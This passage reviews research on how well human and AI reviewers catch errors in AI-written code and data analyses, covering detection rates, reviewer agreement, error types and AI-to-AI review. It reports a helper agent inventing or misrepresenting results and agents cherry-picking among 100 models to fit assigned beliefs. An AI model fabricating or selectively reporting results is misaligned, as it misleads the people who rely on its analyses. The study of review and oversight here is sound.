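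The rejection rate doesn't measure how often maintainers catch errors, because they may reject a working change that is hard to read or doesn't fit the project's style, and may approve a faulty one without noticing the fault. The maintainers turned down 32% of the good human changes, which suggests that they also rejected a fair number of AI changes for reasons other than errors.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses one company's records to look for errors that survived review. If reviewers let more defects through in AI code, the developers who submitted it should have to fix more bugs afterwards. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI pull request than after other pull requests, compared with a usual rate of 45.5%. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which earlier defects should not cause,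 so they seem to have been busier in general.

The study's direct estimate of the remaining difference is 0.3 points, and its p-value of .78 implies a margin of error of about two points either way. This is some evidence against a large increase in defects that authors noticed and fixed within a week. It can't rule out an increase in defects that took longer to surface or that someone else fixed. Some of the fixes may also have been for bugs unrelated to the AI code.

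## How people check data analyses written by AI

Software projects can test a code change automatically before anyone reviews it, but a data analysis that answers the wrong question may still run without crashing and give a believable number. To find out whether people miss more errors in AI analyses than in human ones, researchers would need to give the same reviewers both kinds, with known errors in each. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no such study, although one may exist. Litvak planted errors in human-written papers, but his reviewers were AI systems.

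In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people who analysed data at a large software company to check the work of OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about data. The researchers chose ten of its analyses, eight of which were wrong. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the data at each step.

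The AI made the errors itself, but a person could have made any of them. In one analysis, it was asked how many different products customers had returned, but it counted the units returned. In another, it listed the five best-rated Nivea products but left out everything sold as "Nivea Men".

Participants usually began by working out what the AI had done, and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. Working in this order, they could overlook an error like the missing Nivea products, because code that selects the brand "Nivea" looks correct until someone searches the data for other versions of the name.

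Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check AI analyses, not to measure how often they catch errors, and included no human-written analyses for comparison. Their participants completed 52 reviews. A study would need nearly 400 independent reviews each of AI-written and human-written analyses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60%.

*DashArena* (2026) compares human and AI work directly, but it ranks dashboards (interactive pages of charts) by preference. GPT-5.5 ranked first, though its margin of error overlapped with that of the human-made dashboards. Yet about 14% of GPT-5.5's dashboards failed to display. Even among AI dashboards that loaded and ran properly, manual inspection found 21 defects, seven of them in calculating the data or connecting it to the charts.

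Seven practitioners interviewed for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) also said that AI-generated charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One recalled a chart that looked right but listed the months alphabetically, and a mock-up in which the AI had typed in a wrong performance figure.

### Business users who see no code

Many people who use AI to analyse data can't read the code it writes. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people work on data problems with Bing Chat and found that checking its results frustrated the participants. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether people who can't read code can find the flaws in an AI's analysis.

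Researchers gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a hypothetical television company's sales. The AI was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Participants saw only a description of the AI's methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. A note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

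No flaw was found by all ten participants, and every participant missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and five participants noticed that it tested only $1,000. Like other reviewers, the participants had difficulty noticing omissions. Most failed to notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales, although they worked in marketing, and nobody named the useful variables that it had left out of its sales model.

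For some flaws, reviewers only needed to ask for a clearer answer. When the AI chose a model to predict sales, it reported a mean squared error of about 134 million. The square root is about 11,600, so predictions were typically off by roughly that amount. Nobody can judge that error without knowing the company's usual sales, but one marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method.

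Other flaws are debatable. All ten participants accepted an analysis that looked for the best marketing plan only within the range the company had already tried. Virk and Liu consider this a failure of critical thinking, because a company can spend more on advertising. But the task called for "reasonable ranges", and a statistician might defend the limit because a model's predictions are less reliable outside the range of the data it was built on.

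Virk and Liu don't give an overall detection rate, but a guess from their figures is about 15%. They report that participants identified 79 flaws, 33.3% of which involved marketing knowledge. A third of 79 is not a whole number, but this percentage and the two others they give all fit a total of 54. If participants made 79 finds of 54 different flaws, an average of 1.5 people out of ten found each one. This would be a low rate, but the list probably includes possible improvements that a competent reviewer might not think worth mentioning.

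A second survey tested whether a clearer presentation helps. Eighteen new participants read analyses that the researchers had divided into labelled steps, and for half of the tasks they also saw two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps found the pricing flaw, compared with five of ten in the first survey. This difference could be due to chance (p ≈ .14) or to the second survey's use of newly generated analyses. Only four of the nine who also saw the alternatives found the flaw.

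The alternatives seemed to help on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7 and to hurt on tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives encouraged critical thinking on some tasks and were too technical on others. A simpler explanation may be that some participants were better reviewers. Each participant alternated between the two formats. If the format switched with every task, the same nine people saw the alternatives on every odd-numbered task and only the steps on every even-numbered one. Those nine would then have found more flaws than the other participants on all of these seven tasks.

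The study included no human-written analyses, so the participants might have missed just as much in a colleague's report. Even with a warning, a small bonus and some experience in marketing, they were not reliable reviewers.

### How far trained statisticians agree

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each of 40 AI analyses to three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields. They did not tell the reviewers that an AI had done the work. Reviewers had to fail an analysis if it contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the result.

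The analyses came from agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and studied four questions, such as whether immigration affects support for welfare. The researchers had told each agent to hold one of two opposing beliefs, for instance that immigration laws should be much tougher or much looser. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report different, often opposite, results from the same data.

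Of the 40 analyses, 31 (78%) received a pass from a majority of reviewers, and on average a reviewer passed 69%. These figures don't measure how well reviewers detect errors, because the researchers planted none and don't know which analyses deserved to fail. The 31% that reviewers failed on average would be their detection rate if all 40 analyses were faulty, but their false-alarm rate if all 40 were sound.

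The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Miao and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 when two reviewers always give the same verdict and 0 when they agree no more often than an allowance for chance. The formula is

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of analyses on which the two agree and C is the allowance. With two possible verdicts, C = 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of verdicts that are passes. Here q is 0.69, so C is about 0.43. The reviewers' average AC1 was 0.30, which implies that two of them agreed on about 60% of the analyses.

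Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, has the same form but allows more for agreement by chance. Miao and colleagues avoided it because it can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If two reviewers each fail a different five analyses out of 100, they agree on 90 but get a kappa slightly below zero. The problem is much milder when 31% of verdicts are fails, so it is still useful to compare these reviewers' agreement with what they would have reached if each had passed 69% of the analyses at random.

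| | Observed | Expected from random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers agree | about 60% | 57% |
| At least two of three reviewers pass an analysis | 78% | 77% |

The verdicts therefore look almost random. The sample was only 40 analyses, so the true agreement could be somewhat higher. The analyses may also have been too similar in quality for reviewers to tell apart, because another AI had already checked each one and fixed errors in how it calculated statistical uncertainty. In that case, reviewers would have disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others.

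Reviewers often disagree about human work too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Miao and colleagues' reviewers read a summary that listed the outcome, sample, control variables and statistical method. The two published examples contain neither code nor results. A reviewer who saw only this could not have found a coding mistake, noticed an implausible estimate or known that the agent had picked its result from 100 models. A pass meant only that the plan looked reasonable, because reviewers were told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend.

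### What the original researchers noticed

Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who knew far more about the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had to write a paper, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

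One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also recognised that the method the agent recommended instead was either identical to one published technique or part of another. The agent described that method differently in the main text and the appendix. It also compared the method with its own implementation of a rival one, although the original code was public.

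The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its internal weights. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and that its results did not hold when it tested ten. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then scored the trait by counting typical words. A model could score well by repeating those words without changing in any deeper way. Africa also noted that the paper did not include a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions.

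Some of these criticisms required specialist knowledge. A general reviewer might not have recognised the published techniques or known which comparison was missing. But a careful reader could have questioned the hand-picked traits, or asked whether a few failures showed that something was impossible, and AI reviewers did. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and the final reviews raised many of the same objections. One said that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not establish that there was no advantage.

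The experts differed from the AI reviewers mainly in how much weight they gave each problem. The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning their experiments. Most of the reviews the agents arranged for themselves recommended a "weak reject", which was too generous. Because both papers were poor, the experiment didn't test whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

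Even these experts judged only the finished papers. The logs show five cases of a helper agent inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent caught all five, but if it had missed one, someone who read only the paper would have had little chance of finding it.

The two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months answering the same question in his own way. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which is a reason to prefer his approach but not an error in the agent's paper. The reviewers' specific objections are still convincing because others can check them against the papers. Their scores are harder to interpret because neither man reviewed a human team's attempt at the same question.

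## Why detection rates for human work may not hold for AI work

Most available detection rates come from human work. They apply to AI work only if the errors are similar and the reviewer has as much time and knows as much about the author. If an AI also does the reviewing, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the author.

### The mix of errors

A detection rate is an average over types of error, so it changes when the types do, even if the reviewer is equally good at finding each type. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of slips, such as a wrong cell reference, and 30% of wrong choices, such as an unsuitable method. If 70% of the errors are slips, the detection rate is

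0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

If only 30% are slips, it falls to 45%.

AI systems presumably make few typing mistakes, so more of their errors may be wrong choices. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 failed runs by the AI agent DS-STAR on three sets of data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. The most common error, in about 42% of these, was using the wrong scope or selection of data.

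*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports a different mix, with 57% of wrong answers coming from carrying out a sound plan badly, 31% from a wrong plan and 11% from selecting the wrong data. In one case, code meant to extract a book's publication year picked up digits from its ISBN. This error is closer to a slip, and a reviewer who looked at a few of the extracted years would probably notice it.

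In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong choice of research design matters. Nine AI models each chose a design for estimating a causal effect, then wrote code to carry it out. They got both the estimate and its standard error right 15.0% of the time. When the researchers supplied the right design, along with conventions such as how to calculate the standard error, this rose to 51.5%. Supplying the design and conventions therefore prevented about 43% of the failures.

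A reviewer who checks only the last step can also miss an error made earlier. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), 8.7% of errors arose when a model reused a wrong result from a previous question. The logic after that point was usually correct.

The mix of errors also changes as AI systems improve. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that better models make fewer errors in scope and choice of variables, but still choose wrong methods and misjudge how variables are related. Yan and colleagues' RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations against the data, shifted the mix the other way, towards errors of scope or selection. Compared with DS-STAR, it reduced the share of delivered results with silent errors from 41.8% to 28.1%, but reduced errors of scope or selection only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

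If a reviewer caught 30% of scope errors and 80% of all others, they would catch 59% of DS-STAR's errors and 52% of RADAR's. Despite the lower detection rate, RADAR's results would be more accurate after review, with about 13 of every 100 still wrong, compared with 17 for DS-STAR.

Human analysts also make many wrong choices. More than half of the errors in Panko's wall experiment were omissions. None of the AI studies sorted human errors into the same categories, so they can't show whether AI errors are harder to find on average than human errors.

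### How many analyses arrive wrong

Even if reviewers catch human and AI errors equally well, the share of approved work that is still wrong depends on how much was wrong before review. Zhang and colleagues also had models analyse 100 artificial datasets. Of the 426 analyses that ran without crashing, 15.5% gave a wrong estimate or none that the researchers could extract. The rate varied widely between models. The table applies the formula for surviving errors to some of these models, assuming a reviewer rejects 60% of faulty analyses and 10% of sound ones.

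| Model | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 32% |
| Kimi | 78% | 61% |

These rates could be too low for work that needs precision, because the researchers accepted any estimate within 50% of the reference value. With a 10% tolerance, 27.2% of the 426 analyses would have counted as wrong. But each model had only one attempt, and an agent that can test and correct its code might do better.

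Yan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between AI systems and people. Human experts averaged 0.768 out of 1 on 104 tasks. RADAR scored 0.723 with one language model and 0.738 with another, while other AI systems using the same two models scored between 0.158 and 0.610. A reviewer who knows only that an AI did an analysis therefore knows little about how likely the analysis is to be wrong.

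### More work for each reviewer

AI could also lower detection rates by giving reviewers more to check. Panko's students found fewer errors when they could stop early, so reviewers who hurry will probably miss more errors.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and co-workers followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as much work.

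| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the shares and the totals start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, people were about equally likely to review the AI-written ones and the others, so the AI label doesn't seem to explain these changes.

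The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also stayed about the same. The steady revert rate is some evidence that reviewers did not suddenly let through many more serious defects, since developers should then have had to undo more changes.

An unchanged revert rate doesn't show that reviewers caught the same share of defects. Suppose 10% of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. If AI halves the number of faulty changes and reviewers catch only 20% of them, 40 still get through. The revert rate could stay the same even though the detection rate fell by two thirds. The revert rate also leaves out defects that nobody notices or that developers fix without undoing the change. And the AI reviewers may have caught some of what people missed.

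A similar measure would be even less informative for data analyses, because a wrong average can stay in a report for years without anyone having a reason to withdraw it, while a faulty program may crash or annoy a customer.

In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. They see the drop as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention. Longer pull requests could also explain it, because a reviewer who leaves two comments on twice as many lines has half the comment rate.

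### Questioning the author

A reviewer can ask a human analyst why she dropped 40 patients, and may find an error because her answer makes no sense. The reviewer may also know that she is careful with code but weak on survey weights, and check the weights first. An AI can answer questions too, but it may not give the real reason for its choice, and its past record may stop being a good guide when its developer updates the model.

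The person who asked the AI for the work is sometimes the only one who checks it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that this happened with 40.1% of AI agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent check. Whether AI code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the requester counts as a reviewer or as the author. Requesters may not notice a mistake in the result if it came from their own instructions, just as authors often overlook their own errors.

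An AI agent can record every step of its work, which few human analysts do. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, combining two tables silently dropped a year of data, and RADAR's record showed that the year was missing. When the researchers switched off RADAR's checks, feedback and repairs, silent errors across 1,054 tasks rose from 289 to 377. But these checks were automatic, so the result doesn't show whether people would find more errors with the records.

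Human reviewers may not read a paper's code. In Kim and colleagues' study of AI reviews of *Nature* papers, an AI reported a fault that, if correct, meant the paper's core data were wrong. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it.

AI analyses are cheap to repeat. RADAR completed all 104 tasks for $1.16 with the cheaper of its two main models, or about one cent each. A reviewer could run an analysis ten times and investigate any differences. This would reveal choices that change between runs, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

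### When the reviewer is also an AI

An AI reviewer that misreads a question the same way the AI author did will approve the wrong answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to miss many of the same errors, because they share training data and design. Even programs written independently by different people failed together more often than they would have by chance.

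AI tools already review some AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 84% of these cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. There were fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third. The counts include only AI reviewers that the researchers could identify, so the true number is probably higher.

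GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's AI reviewer does more than one in five code reviews on the site. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that the same Codex model both writes and reviews code. Over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, but reactions don't measure how many errors the model missed.

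*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much the errors found by two reviews overlap. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Of the errors that at least one of two Claude reviews found, both found 52.2%. For reviews by different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%.

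This could be because GPT-5.4 had different blind spots or because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews did. Song worked alone, the paper has had no peer review, and the original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

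*Broken by Default* (2026) provides some evidence that models can recognise their own mistakes. The researchers gave 89 pieces of code with proven security flaws back to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. However, the models knew what kind of flaw to look for, and every piece of code had one, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

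Having a different model review the work doesn't always help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised each other's solutions to programming problems as well as their own. GPT-5.5's solutions improved whichever model reviewed them. But when GPT-5.5 revised Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13, whereas Claude fixed 3 and broke 3 when it revised its own.

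Different companies' models can also make the same mistake. On one of Zhang and colleagues' early tasks, models from two companies both gave an estimate of 5.075, when the reference value was 1.428. Comparing only those two answers would have given false confidence. Even so, Litvak's AI reviewers together caught many more planted errors than the best one did alone, so their misses overlapped only partly.

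*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often AI reviewers catch naturally occurring errors in AI work. Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard set of tests. Stronger tests and further checks showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33% of the wrong changes at low effort and 55% at high effort. Across all three models and effort settings, the reviewers also rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

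If 17% of changes are wrong before review, as Shen and colleagues found for similar code, about 9% of the changes Opus accepts at high effort would be wrong. But for 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. Some of the researchers also work for a company that makes an AI review tool. The study did not compare models' reviews of their own code with their reviews of other models' code, so it can't show how much shared blind spots contributed to the misses.

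### Which differences researchers have measured

| Difference | Likely effect on the detection rate | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Error mix | Lower if there are more wrong choices and fewer slips | Types of AI error, but not human errors in the same categories |
| Prevalence | None directly, but it changes how much passed work is wrong | Error rates for different AI systems |
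| Volume | Lower | Less human review, but not the effect on detection |
| Questioning the author | Lower if reviewers learn less from an AI's answers | Nothing direct |
| Logs and repeated runs | Higher if reviewers use them | Fewer errors with automatic checks, but not the effect on human reviewers |
| Shared blind spots | Lower when an AI reviews similar AI work | Overlap between AI reviewers, but not between an author's natural errors and a reviewer's misses |

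The volume of AI work is probably the strongest reason to expect lower detection rates in practice, because the extra workload and the decline in human review are both well documented at one company. But it would lower detection rates for human work there too, since the same reviewers check both.
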